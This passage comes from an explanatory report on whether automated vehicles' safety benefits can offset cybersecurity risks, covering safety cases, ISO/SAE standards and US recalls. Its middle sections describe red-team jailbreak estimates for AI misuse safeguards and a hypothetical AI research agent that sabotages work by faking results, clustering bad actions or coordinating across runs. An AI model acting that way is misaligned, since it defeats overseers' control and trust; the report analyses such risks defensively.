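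Johnson and Kelly reject combining safety and security risk into one number because it would discard too much information about uncertainty. They would use an attacker's opportunity and access to help decide how much assurance a system needs. Their objection fairly applies to the break-even calculation, which makes the probability of an attack appear as certain as the crash rate. But a company that releases a car has judged, at least implicitly, that the benefit of fewer crashes outweighs the risk of attack.

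The framework helps engineers notice when a security problem undermines a safety claim, but it doesn't show them how to trade one risk against another. SCSC's Security Informed Safety Working Group was still developing guidance on that question after the 2025 document was published. Johnson and Kelly's paper describes a proposal and its expected benefits but reports no trial results.

### Waymo's release criteria

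Waymo's own approval process avoids a single number as well. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that the company uses before it releases new software, enters a new area or changes the vehicle. Five of them show how cybersecurity fits beside driving performance:

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Standard of comparison |
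|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | How hard it would be to exploit known weaknesses, and how much harm would follow | Level of risk, for example on a grid of possibility and impact |
| Collision avoidance testing | Whether the car avoids conflicts that other road users start | A reference driver, such as a model of one who is unimpaired and watching the conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity | An adjusted human benchmark |
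| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Target rates |
| High-severity assessment | Behaviour in foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury | Minimum requirements |

Waymo's cybersecurity criterion uses the difficulty of an attack in place of its probability, much like the attack-feasibility ratings in technical standards. Waymo may also estimate how likely someone is to try, if it has the information. It doesn't compare the risk of attack with human driving or add it to the collision forecast. Favarò and colleagues state that nobody can yet combine such different sources of risk into one fully quantitative total. Waymo therefore doesn't rely on the net-safety argument alone when it approves a release, even though its crash record provides the best evidence for that argument.

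None of the twelve criteria formally takes priority, so a security weakness doesn't automatically stop a release, and a low predicted collision rate doesn't automatically excuse the weakness. Senior staff weigh all twelve, and a safety board makes the final decision. Single events have blocked or restricted deployments. The paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how serious a weakness would have to be to hold back software that drives very well.

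Waymo also sorts its criteria by the part of the service they cover. It places cybersecurity only in the "architectural" layer, which includes the vehicle, sensors and computers, while remote assistance belongs to the "operational" layer. The criterion's text mentions vulnerabilities in the whole service, so it may cover remote assistance despite its label. But many cars were delayed in the San Francisco blackout because they relied on the same remote staff, so a complete safety case would have to cover an attack on remote assistance.

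According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), crash data collected after a release help confirm the predictions made before it. Data collected after a release can't confirm a cybersecurity prediction in the same way if nobody seriously tries to attack the system.

Release decisions can still limit an attack's reach. Waymo introduces new software in stages and sets a maximum mileage for the fleet. If a company needed 12 hours to notice and stop a malicious update, it could limit each update to 0.14% of its cars during that time, the share at which one attack a year was tolerable in the break-even example. An adaptive attacker could get around this by delaying the harmful code until every car had received it, so staged release works best against faults that appear early.

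### From red-team effort to a risk threshold

General-purpose AI models have no equivalent of a crash rate for deliberate misuse, so developers have to start from attack experiments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack programs can consistently get past the safeguards of leading models, but that developers have made them work much harder to do it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found that safeguards had improved but attackers still succeeded at a high rate. A developer's claim that its safeguards slow attackers down is therefore more credible than a claim that nobody can break them.

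Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built a safety case on this idea for a hypothetical AI assistant. Its top claim is that, with safeguards in place, the assistant will not add more than a set amount of expected harm a year. The case concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer makes its estimate in five steps:

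1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need.
2. A red team, a group of people paid to break the safeguards, tries to get useful answers. The developer records how long each member takes and how many requests each one gets answered.
3. The developer adds the time that attackers would lose when it bans their accounts, then extends the results into a curve. The curve gives the time needed to get any number of answers.
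4. Experts estimate how many novices will try each year, how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time and how much damage a success would do.
5. The developer calculates the expected harm with the assistant and without it. The difference is called uplift, and it must stay below the threshold.

For each situation, the expected harm in a year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

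Here, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of effort, and f(t) is the distribution of attempt lengths. The integral averages the chance of success over all attempts.

Safeguards change p(t) by making the same progress take longer. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then:

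p(with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days) = p(without safeguards, after r/Q days)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs answers to 300 requests to have a 10% chance of success, and has no chance before that. At five requests a day, this takes 60 days. The red team's results imply another 90 days to get past the safeguards, for a total of 150. Without an AI assistant, the same progress takes 200 days. Fifty people try each year, and each success does $100 million of damage.

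| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Successes a year | Uplift a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 1% | 0.05 | None |
| Assistant with safeguards | 150 | 2% | 0.10 | $5 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 20% | 1.00 | $95 million |

If the threshold is $10 million, the developer can release the assistant with safeguards but not without them. The safeguards work in this example even though the red team broke them, because few novices would persist for 150 days.

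Uplift measures only the harm that the assistant adds, just as a fair comparison of vehicles counts only the attack deaths that automation adds. It excludes the assistant's benefits. Clymer and colleagues mention another possible argument, that AI could improve society's defenses enough to be safe on balance despite some misuse, but they leave it out of their case.

The threshold limits mean risk. The model assumes that attempts are independent, although one published method could help many novices at once. If the estimated chance of success for each attempt is right, this dependence doesn't change the expected total, but it makes a year with several successes more likely. A developer worried about such years would need a separate limit on their probability.

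### Building in time to respond

Safeguards can fail suddenly after release, when far more people start looking for weaknesses. In the example case, the red team therefore keeps working as long as the assistant is in use. Its members can search the internet and buy attack methods on black markets, as real attackers might. If they find the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

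Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline in a simulation. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears, which gets past the safeguards for any request. Novices who are already partway through then progress at the faster rate. In the invented example, someone who had spent 75 of the 150 days would need only 30 more. With the researchers' settings, the risk crossed the threshold after three months, so a one-month response was fast enough.

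The three-month estimate depends on how long a novice needs to cause harm, and the paper accepts that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone do it in a few days. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try. In practice it might, and the risk could then cross the threshold sooner. An attack that steers thousands of moving cars would take minutes, so a fleet operator could not rely on a monthly review and would need limits that work before anyone responds.

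### Assuming that every error is as harmful as possible

Buhl and colleagues consider a different danger, that the AI system itself tries to cause harm. Their sketch covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The developer trains the agent through debates in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a simulated human judge picks the winner, which receives a reward. The researchers hope to show that this training keeps the share of wrong or dishonest outputs below a small threshold, ε.

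A low error rate doesn't make an agent safe if the agent chooses to make its errors when they do the most damage. The sketch therefore assumes that every error leads to the worst possible outcome. It then limits what the agent can do. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, which the developer resets after each run, and each finished research paper is checked through several rounds of debate. The safety claim is that serious sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and that the agent can't take that many in one run.

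Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, ε is 0.1% and Z is 10. It would take one bad action per run on average. If bad actions occurred independently, the chance of ten or more in the same run would be about one in nine million. But an agent that wanted to cause harm could group them. Over 100 runs, the same average allows 100 bad actions, and ten in one run would be enough to reach Z. The limit must therefore hold within every run, not just on average, which is why Buhl and colleagues keep training the agent while it works and isolate the runs from each other.

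The misuse case uses an estimate of the typical damage from a successful misuse attempt, while the debate sketch uses the largest possible damage from each error and limits the number of errors. The second approach doesn't require guessing what an attacker will choose, but it works only if no single action can do unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues say that this condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems, and that current techniques can't support a strong version of their argument.

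A car company could use the same reasoning if each remote command could do no more than stop one car. In the Manhattan model, an attacker would then need about 2,500 successful commands to break up the street network, and the company could limit how many commands its servers send per hour. If one command could steer the whole fleet, Z would be one and a low error rate would not be enough.

### Weak red teams and uncertain numbers

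A red team may be less skilled or less motivated than real attackers, so it may overestimate how long the safeguards delay them. In the invented example, suppose novices actually need 30 extra days to get past the safeguards, not 90. They could then finish in 90 days in total, and if 10% persist that long, the uplift rises from $5 million to $45 million a year. Overestimating the delay by a factor of three would therefore make the risk estimate nine times too low.

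Clymer and colleagues try to make the red team stronger than the attackers it represents. The developer hires skilled contractors and pays them a bonus for breaking the safeguards. The contractors own no shares in the company, so they don't gain if the assistant is released. They can attempt the easiest requests first, which a real attacker with a particular goal could not always do. A public reward scheme brings in more people.

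These precautions make the estimate more cautious about novices, but not about a well-funded group or a government. An average over the team could also mislead. If most members need 90 days and one needs five, that person could publish the method and save everyone else the work. Continuous testing may detect such a method once it is public, but a group that keeps the method secret could use it for much longer.

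The uplift model's estimates can look more reliable than they are, because most of its inputs are expert judgements. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Caution can also distort the result. If experts double each of five numbers that the model multiplies together, to be on the safe side, the final estimate is 32 times too high. A developer might then keep a useful system off the market, or stop taking the warnings seriously.

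The uncertainty remains when a safety case leaves out the numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one developer's framework for mentioning "a high overall recall rate" in catching misuse without giving a figure. Without one, nobody could tell whether the developer had met its own standard. An uncertain estimate at least lets a critic change one input and see whether the decision changes. It would help to report each assessment's result with a measure of confidence, a practice Vankeirsbilck lists in *Co-assuring Security and Safety during software Development*.

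### Searching for defeaters

The person who writes a safety case usually knows what conclusion their employer wants. They can choose a convenient threshold, describe a weak attacker or collect only favourable evidence, and still produce a diagram in which every claim has support. The structure of a safety case therefore doesn't guarantee that its judgements are correct. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) argues that safety cases for advanced AI need a better foundation and should draw on methods already used in older safety-critical industries.

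Listing defeaters gives the writer a reason to look for problems. Buhl and colleagues attach them to individual pieces of evidence. One defeater is that the agent may become more capable during use and find ways to cause harm with fewer actions. Another is that separate runs may find a way to coordinate. When they have no evidence for a claim, they leave its evidence box blank, so a reader can see from the diagram that the argument is incomplete. This gap would be much harder to see in a long report.

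A defeater is more useful if someone can check whether it has come true. BSI (2025), Britain's standards body, offers a guide to the assumptions behind combined safety and security work, with indicators that engineers can measure. In the vehicle case, an engineer could count the programs and passwords that the backup computer shares with the main one. The company would have to review claim 4 before releasing any update that increased that number.

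The people who search for defeaters also need some independence. At Waymo, the main writers of the safety case neither developed nor run the approval methods. Favarò and colleagues say this separation helps find gaps in knowledge and reduces confirmation bias. Another reviewer checks the case, but all of these people work for Waymo. Outside reviewers would have less reason to favour a release, though they might know less about the system.

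Even a good search can't prove that the list of defeaters is complete. The misuse case includes the claim that its safeguards will stay in place, which rests partly on a judgement that nobody outside the company seems both able and motivated to remove them. Someone who stole a copy of the model could remove the safeguards from that copy without having to break those on the public service. A reviewer could add such a theft as a defeater and ask for evidence about the company's security.

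An adaptive attacker will look for routes of attack that the safety case leaves out. A developer therefore has good reason to pay outsiders for finding these routes, as well as for getting through the defences the case describes.

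## What security and safety standards require

Manufacturers support much of a vehicle's safety case by showing that they followed published standards. Six of these matter most for automated vehicles. None has a rule that lets a low crash rate make up for a security weakness, although some allow a comparison with human drivers.

| Standard | Subject | Edition and status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in a car's electronics | Second edition, 2018; third expected in 2028 |
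| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise when nothing is broken | First edition, 2022 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on a vehicle's electronics | First edition, 2021; second expected in 2029 |
| BSI PAS 11281 | The effect of security on safety | 2018 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of automated driving systems | First edition, April 2025; due for revision since that December |

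The expected dates come from Omnex (2026), a consultancy that trains companies in these standards.

### Where a comparison with human drivers could enter

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well people could avoid the harm. These ratings determine a grade from A to D, and D requires the strictest engineering. A fault that could kill and that people could seldom avoid gets a D if the situation is common, but only an A if it is very rare. This makes sense for accidents, but an attacker can deliberately trigger the fault in the rare situation.

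A grade of D also does not prove resistance to attack. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) cite work showing that deliberately induced faults can defeat certain grade D chips, which run two processors in step to catch errors.

ISO 21448 covers cases such as a camera that works as designed but mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Developers set their own criteria for how much risk may remain, and they can base those criteria on positive risk balance. Of the six standards, this one comes closest to the net-safety argument. However, its scope excludes cybersecurity threats, so a developer can't use positive risk balance under this standard to excuse them.

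UL 4600 lists what a safety case for an autonomous product must address but does not set an acceptable level of risk. A developer could include its crash record in the safety case but would still need the security plan that the standard requires.

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), requires a cybersecurity case, which it defines as a "structured argument supported by evidence to state that risks are not unreasonable". The definition does not mention human drivers or the vehicle's benefits.

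PAS 11281 is a British code of practice about how security problems become safety problems. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher write in *Impact of security on safety* that developers who follow the code have to consider whether security concerns change the system's boundaries, the list of systems that could affect safety, the people involved and the assumptions behind the design. They expected the industry to find this challenging.

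ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or TS 5083, gives guidance for cars that drive themselves under set conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. It replaced an ISO report that grew out of a 2019 white paper by a dozen carmakers and suppliers. The white paper aimed at a positive risk balance but listed protection from security threats as a separate principle, so carmakers had to address both. It also counted an emergency stop among its "minimal risk" manoeuvres, which the security blog Shostack + Friends called surprising. An attacker who could forge the command to stop could send it when stopping is most dangerous.

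### A threat analysis of a forged stop command

ISO/SAE 21434 describes a method for analysing such threats, and UN Regulation 155 makes this kind of analysis a legal requirement. Suppose a robotaxi operator's staff can send a car a command to stop, and the car obeys if the command has a valid digital signature. The ratings in this example are invented, but the scales are examples given in the standard.

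1. The team identifies the asset, which is the stop command. The property to protect is its integrity, since the car should obey only commands that the operator really sent.
2. It describes a damage scenario: the car brakes hard in the middle of a junction and another vehicle hits it. Bloomfield and colleagues identified a similar hazard when they analysed a research vehicle.
3. It rates the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The criteria derive from ISO 26262, as *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes. The collision could kill someone, so the safety impact is severe.
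4. It states the threat scenario, which is that someone forges the command, and works out the attack paths that could lead to it. In this example there is one: an attacker finds a flaw in how the car checks signatures and uses it to send a false command.
5. It rates the feasibility of that path.
6. It combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. It decides how to treat the risk.

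For step 5, the team can add up points for five factors. More points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Level in this example | Points | Range of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months | 17 | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted | 3 | 0 (public) to 11 (strictly confidential) |
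| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made tools) |

The total is 26. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The team then looks up the risk value in a matrix:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
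| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The forged command has a severe impact and very low feasibility, so its risk value is 2. If the team had expected the victims to survive and rated the impact as major, the value would have been 1. Under the standard, the manufacturer could then have skipped the requirements for the security concept, product development and validation for this threat. It would still have had to treat the risk, but could have done so less rigorously.

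In step 7 the manufacturer can avoid the risk by removing the remote command, reduce it with better protection, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. According to *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), this decision depends mainly on the impact and feasibility ratings. The lives that automated driving saves are not an input, but a manufacturer could mention them when explaining why it retained a risk, since the standard leaves room for judgement about which risks are unreasonable.

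The choice of treatment affects how long the result stays valid. Suppose the manufacturer redesigns the car so that a stop command only makes it use its own sensors to look for a safe place to pull over. If this lowers the impact to moderate, the risk value falls to 1. If forging the command then became easy, the value would rise to 3, compared with 5 without the redesign.

### Why feasibility replaces a probability

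A feasibility rating replaces p, the break-even calculation's yearly probability of an attack. Engineers can judge feasibility by studying the car, even if nobody has ever attacked one. Cobos, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite, in *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach*, trace the car industry's use of this idea to EVITA, a European research project that used the difficulty of an attack as a stand-in for its likelihood.

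An advantage of this scoring is that a manufacturer doesn't earn a better score just because several years have passed without an attack, but the five factors leave out motive. The forged command would score 26 both for a company that nobody dislikes and for one that a hostile government wants to harm, although the second faces a much higher p. A rating of very low feasibility would not be very reassuring if that government could commit six months and a few experts to the attack.

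A small change in the estimated time can also change the feasibility rating sharply. An attack that takes up to a month gets 4 points for time, but one that takes up to six months gets 17. If the forged command took four weeks to develop instead of five, its total would fall from 26 to 13 and its feasibility would go from very low to high, skipping the two ratings in between. Few teams could estimate the time that precisely. Breier and Hou cite a report from within the industry that the method gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently.

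### Risk values and lives saved

Risk values only rank threats. A threat rated 4 needs attention before one rated 2, but it isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and two threats rated 2 don't add up to one rated 4. The ratings also can't be weighed against the 138 lives a year in the break-even example, because they measure neither the probability of an attack nor the number of deaths it would cause.

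This makes it hard for a manufacturer to use its crash record to offset a serious threat, but it also means a regulator can't use the ratings to tell whether a security requirement prevents more deaths than it causes. If a manufacturer delayed a very safe fleet by a year to lower one threat's rating from 3 to 2, the delay might cause more deaths than the attack would.

Even as a ranking, the scale can hide important differences. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) simulated attacks on a lane-keeping system. One stealthy attack pushed the vehicle out of its lane for about nine seconds, and none of the seven attack monitors raised an alarm more than 2.4% of the time. Conventional attacks set off alarms 66% to 100% of the time. The standard's method gave the maximum risk value to both the stealthy attack and four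 of the conventional ones. The paper proposes a version of the score that includes measured detection rates. The simulated vehicle weighed 380 kg and travelled at 20 km/h, so the exact rates may not apply to production cars.

### One car or a whole fleet

An attacker who can forge a stop command for one robotaxi may be able to forge it for all of them. A risk analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 could easily miss this, because the standard describes security engineering "from the perspective of a single item", meaning one function of a vehicle, such as braking. It defines a damage scenario as harm affecting "a road user". One death is enough for the highest impact rating, so a thousand deaths can't get a higher one. EVITA's earlier scale had an extra level for deadly attacks on several vehicles.

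ISO/SAE 21434 also excludes the servers that send commands to the fleet, although a manufacturer may consider them. Krzeszewski (2025), who helps lead the group that writes the standard, reports in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that the next edition will still exclude such external systems and will refer to other standards for them. PAS 11281 has a wider audience, including local authorities and companies that provide remote services to vehicles, according to the security company NCC Group (2025).

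The scoring can also underrate attacks that begin with one car and spread. The standard gives two other example methods for rating feasibility besides the points method, and Breier and Hou show that both rate every attack that needs physical access as very low. A poorly protected key that works on every car therefore gets the same rating as a well-protected key that works on one. Yet an attacker can buy a spare part or a whole car and study it for as long as necessary. Breier and Hou would require manufacturers to prove by testing that their hardware can resist any attack that has a major or severe impact and produces a result that could be used against other vehicles.

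Fowler and Maple (2022), in *Affected Vehicle Population in Automotive Cyber Risk Assessments*, proposed making the number of vehicles part of the impact rating. They collected 27 incidents and demonstrations from 25 years and used UK registration figures to set example thresholds:

| Vehicles affected | Impact rating |
|---|---|
| 1 million or more | Severe |
| 300,000 to 1 million | Major |
| 25,000 to 300,000 | Moderate |
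| Fewer than 25,000 | Negligible |

This scale would help rate the web-portal flaws that exposed millions of cars, but it doesn't suit robotaxis. It would rate all 829 Waymos in the San Francisco blackout area as negligible, along with the 2,500 stopped cars that could break up Manhattan's street network. A better scale would also consider how many of the affected cars are in the same place and what each one can do.

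Simulation can take this into account. In *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues model traffic with and without an attack, including one that disables vehicles on a section of London's M25 motorway. They rate the operational impact as negligible if traffic keeps at least 75% of its normal speed and flow, and as severe if these fall below 25%. Their method divides the road network into zones and averages the results, weighted by zone, which can hide a severe failure in one of them. If traffic stops in one of ten equally weighted zones and the other nine are unaffected, the average speed is 90% of normal and the method rates the impact as negligible, even if the blocked zone contains the hospital. An assessor can avoid this by giving important roads more weight or rating each zone separately.

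### How AI can make a score out of date

A feasibility score reflects what experts know when they assign it. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), the AI developer Anthropic reported that one of its models, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

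HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Before July, a cautious analyst might have assumed that finding such an attack would take several experts more than six months, which scores 27 points for time and expertise alone. Sixty hours with one expert scores 7. If the other factors scored zero, the feasibility rating would rise from very low to high. The $100,000 does not clearly fit any of the five factors, although it would stop many amateurs.

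This comparison is limited because HAWK was only a candidate for a US standard and no car depended on it. Even when a signature scheme has been weakened, forging a signature might still be far too hard. Attackers also usually have easier options than breaking the mathematics. Of the ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou examined, seven involved a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked a cryptographic computation. AI models that find ordinary software flaws may therefore affect car security more than models that find new mathematics.

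The scores for those flaws could go out of date in the same way. If a model cut the time needed to forge the stop command from six months to a week, the total would fall from 26 to 10 and the risk value would rise from 2 to 5, even though the car had not changed.

Publishing a method can have the same effect. In one of Breier and Hou's examples, the first person to carry out a hardware attack needs up to six months, and the total is 27. Someone who follows the published procedure needs no more than a week, and the total is 11.

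Knowledge scores can also turn out to be wrong. Ud din and Ahmed compared their lane-keeping attack with an earlier type that requires confidential design data. Their attack was about as damaging and as hard to detect, but it didn't need that data and scored 13 points lower, which raised its feasibility from low to high.

ISO/SAE 21434 accounts for evolving attack techniques by requiring manufacturers to watch for new vulnerabilities and manage them until support for the vehicle ends. A manufacturer that follows the standard should notice when an old score no longer holds. But correcting the score doesn't protect the cars already on the road. They may stay in service for well over a decade, and a weakness in a chip is much harder to repair than one in software.

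### Revisions and proposals in 2026

Breier and Hou propose scoring a hardware attack from the start as if someone had already published the method. The manufacturer would get credit for resistance only once it had evidence, such as test results. They designed this rule for hardware, but it would also suit attacks that an AI model might discover, because the score wouldn't depend on how long the first discovery takes. The rule could make some attacks look easier than they are, and testing every component would be expensive, so their method requires evidence only where a successful attack would have serious enough consequences.

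ISO and SAE are working on a supplement, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) lists as a draft dated July 2026. It covers cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how thorough the engineering must be, and targeted attack feasibility, which is the rating a manufacturer wants an attack to have once the defences are in place. For example, a carmaker could tell a supplier that forging a command must have low feasibility or less. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected the targets to appear only in an informative annex, which would make them optional. A target also needs a date for rechecking, since a component that meets it in 2026 might not two years later.

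The assurance levels could make assessments more independent. Wooderson (2026), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, proposes that for the highest level, the assessor should be independent of the department that did the work, including its managers and budget. ISO 26262 already has this rule for grade D. But the level depends on the impact and on how an attacker reaches the system. In the example in the 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434, an attack that needs physical access gets the lowest level available for its impact. A fleet-wide key that someone could extract from a spare part might therefore receive little scrutiny.

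Krzeszewski expected work on the second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 to start in 2026 and take at least three years. Manufacturers can change how they score attacks before that edition is published, because the current one lets them choose the rating method.

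## How vehicle regulators have treated the argument

Manufacturers rate the threats to their own cars, but regulators decide whether a car may be sold and whether its maker must fix a security weakness. In the decisions below, no regulator accepted a low crash rate as an excuse for a security weakness, though some used average crash rates to help decide how well an automated car must drive.

### The 2015 Fiat Chrysler recall

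Fiat Chrysler knew about the flaw in its Jeeps for about eighteen months before Miller and Valasek demonstrated it publicly. Its American company, FCA US (2015), told the regulator that an outside security test had found the problem in January 2014. A port on the car's radio was open by mistake and accepted commands without checking who sent them. The company began putting better software into new cars in July 2014, but it did not release an update for 2013 and 2014 models until July 16, 2015. It planned to offer that update as a free service, not as a recall.

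On July 21, the day the magazine article about the hack appeared, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for a safety recall. Two days later the company agreed to recall about 1.4 million vehicles but denied that they had a defect. The company knew of no accident, injury or real-world hack connected with the flaw. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), which opened a follow-up investigation, lists no complaints, crashes, injuries or deaths. Its only entry, under "other", is for the researchers' demonstration.

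NHTSA asked for the recall of 1.4 million vehicles with a clean record because two people had shown what an attacker could do. This is the clearest case of a regulator refusing to let a good record offset a weakness, but it is a limited precedent. The company recalled the vehicles voluntarily, so NHTSA never had to formally find that the flaw was a defect, and no court reviewed the question. The company also argued only that nobody had attacked its cars, whereas a robotaxi company could claim that its cars save lives overall.

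FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) adds that using the flaw took extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time writing code. That describes the first attack well, but someone who had bought and studied one car might then have reached others over the mobile network, so the need for physical access gave the rest of the fleet little protection. The report also estimates, without explanation, that 1% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Unlike a bad batch of bolts, a flaw in shared software is normally present in every car that runs it.

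The mobile network made the quickest fix. By July 23 it had blocked access to the open port across the country, which removed the known long-range risk. The carmaker said the remaining risk had a range of about 30 metres and affected only the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to a mobile hotspot. Updating the software took much longer, because owners had to install it from a USB drive or visit a dealer. According to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), a quarter of the vehicles still lacked the update after nine months. By July 2017 the carmaker had repaired nearly 99%.

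The investigation also showed that complaint counts are a poor measure of attacks, because publicity can raise them sharply without any confirmed attack. *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*, a reprint of NHTSA's closing summary, describes 30 reports of thefts or odd behaviour that owners blamed on possible hacking. Owners submitted 26 of them after the magazine article. Most concerned features such as the radio or air conditioning, though three involved stalled engines and one involved sudden acceleration. Investigators confirmed no hacking in any of them.

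### When a software flaw is a defect

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve a car's safety before it goes on sale. Its main power is to order a recall when a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. In April 2016, a draft bulletin from NHTSA (2016) proposed five factors for deciding whether a security weakness meets that test:

1. How long ago somebody discovered the weakness.
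2. How much expertise an attacker needs.
3. Whether knowledge of the system is public or restricted.
4. How long the attacker's window of opportunity is.
5. Whether the attack needs standard or highly specialised equipment.

The last four also appear in the points method of ISO/SAE 21434, published five years later, but the time factor is different. The standard uses how long an attacker would need, while the draft used the time since discovery and did not explain how that should affect the result. Six months since discovery could suggest a higher risk, because attackers have had longer to prepare. A manufacturer might instead argue that six months without an attack show a low risk, which would make the clean record part of the decision again.

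Under the draft, NHTSA could act before anyone had exploited a weakness, because it is foreseeable that hackers will try. A flaw in a car's Wi-Fi or entertainment system that gave remote access to the brakes, steering or accelerator might be enough for a recall.

Several comments on the draft called for more review of software and cybersecurity. NHTSA (2016) left the five factors out of the final bulletin, issued that September, and deferred the subject to later guidance. It also removed a malicious cyberattack from the draft's examples of harm, leaving only fire and stalling. The agency added that cybersecurity was still within its authority. It published voluntary security practices the following month and updated them in 2022.

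The final bulletin kept two general principles that apply to attacks. A defect exists when engineers know the cause of a software hazard, even if the software has never failed. A low expected frequency may matter less when the hazard is substantial. NHTSA may also treat a manufacturer's failure to provide secure updates as a defect if that failure creates a safety risk. The bulletin is not binding, but it relies on binding court decisions. In a 1977 case about carburettors that could cause engine fires, a federal appeals court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries could be unreasonably large. Courts have taken a similar view of faults that make a driver lose control.

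This makes it hard to defend a flaw with the net-safety argument. The fleet of a million cars in the break-even example saves about 138 lives a year. If a steering flaw in those cars were likely to kill one person a year, the fleet would still save about 137 lives on balance, but the flaw would be a safety defect. NHTSA may compare a part's failure rate with the rate for similar parts or cars, but that comparison doesn't count the crashes that the car prevents in other situations.

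Supporters of the net-safety argument need not object to a recall, because people can usually keep using their cars while the manufacturer repairs them. The choice is then between the same safe fleet with or without the flaw. Average safety becomes relevant when no repair is ready and the only protection is to take the cars off the road. Stopping the example fleet for a month would cause 11 or 12 more deaths, because people would go back to driving themselves. If an attack would kill 1,000 people, stopping the fleet would save lives on average only if the chance of an attack during that month were above about 1.2%.

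The bulletin gives no method for making that choice. It states that both the law and the benefits of new technology will guide the agency. A low crash rate could therefore affect how quickly or strictly NHTSA acts, but it could not make a dangerously flawed part sound.

The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2017 but the Senate did not, would have barred companies from selling an automated car without a written cybersecurity plan. The plan would have given NHTSA something to check before an attack, but requiring a plan is much weaker than requiring companies to show that the car resists attackers.

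### Banning suppliers on national-security grounds

A second US department has treated attacks on cars as a matter of national security. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on connected vehicles, meaning cars that communicate with outside networks. Starting with model year 2027, companies may not import or sell passenger cars whose automated-driving or communications software comes from a supplier owned by, controlled by or under the jurisdiction of China or Russia. The ban on communications hardware from such suppliers starts with model year 2030.

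The ban does not take crash records into account. Baidu's chief executive claims that Apollo Go is about ten times as safe as human drivers, but even if that is right, the ban would still apply to Baidu's driving software. A company can apply for a special authorisation, which depends on whether it can reduce the security risk.

The rule addresses a kind of attack that ordinary tests are bad at detecting. A supplier that wanted to sabotage its own product could hide harmful code in it, give the code a valid digital signature and activate it years later through an update. Testers might never find the code, and a long record of safe driving would not be evidence that it was absent. If a government could order a supplier to do this, the supplier's nationality is relevant evidence about the risk.

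Nationality is a crude measure of security, though, because carmakers could comply with the rule by replacing a well-protected Chinese component with a badly protected one from another country. The rule would not have prevented the Jeep hack, since the recall report lists Harman, with an address in Michigan, as the maker of the radios. The rule may reduce the number of governments that could attack from inside the supply chain, but criminals and foreign agents can still break in from outside.

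### Regulation 155

Most car-making countries outside North America use type approval, in which an authority checks an example of a new model before the manufacturer can sell it. These countries have agreed common rules through the United Nations, including Regulation 155, which dates from 2020. The title of *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) indicates that it covers both the vehicle and the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system.

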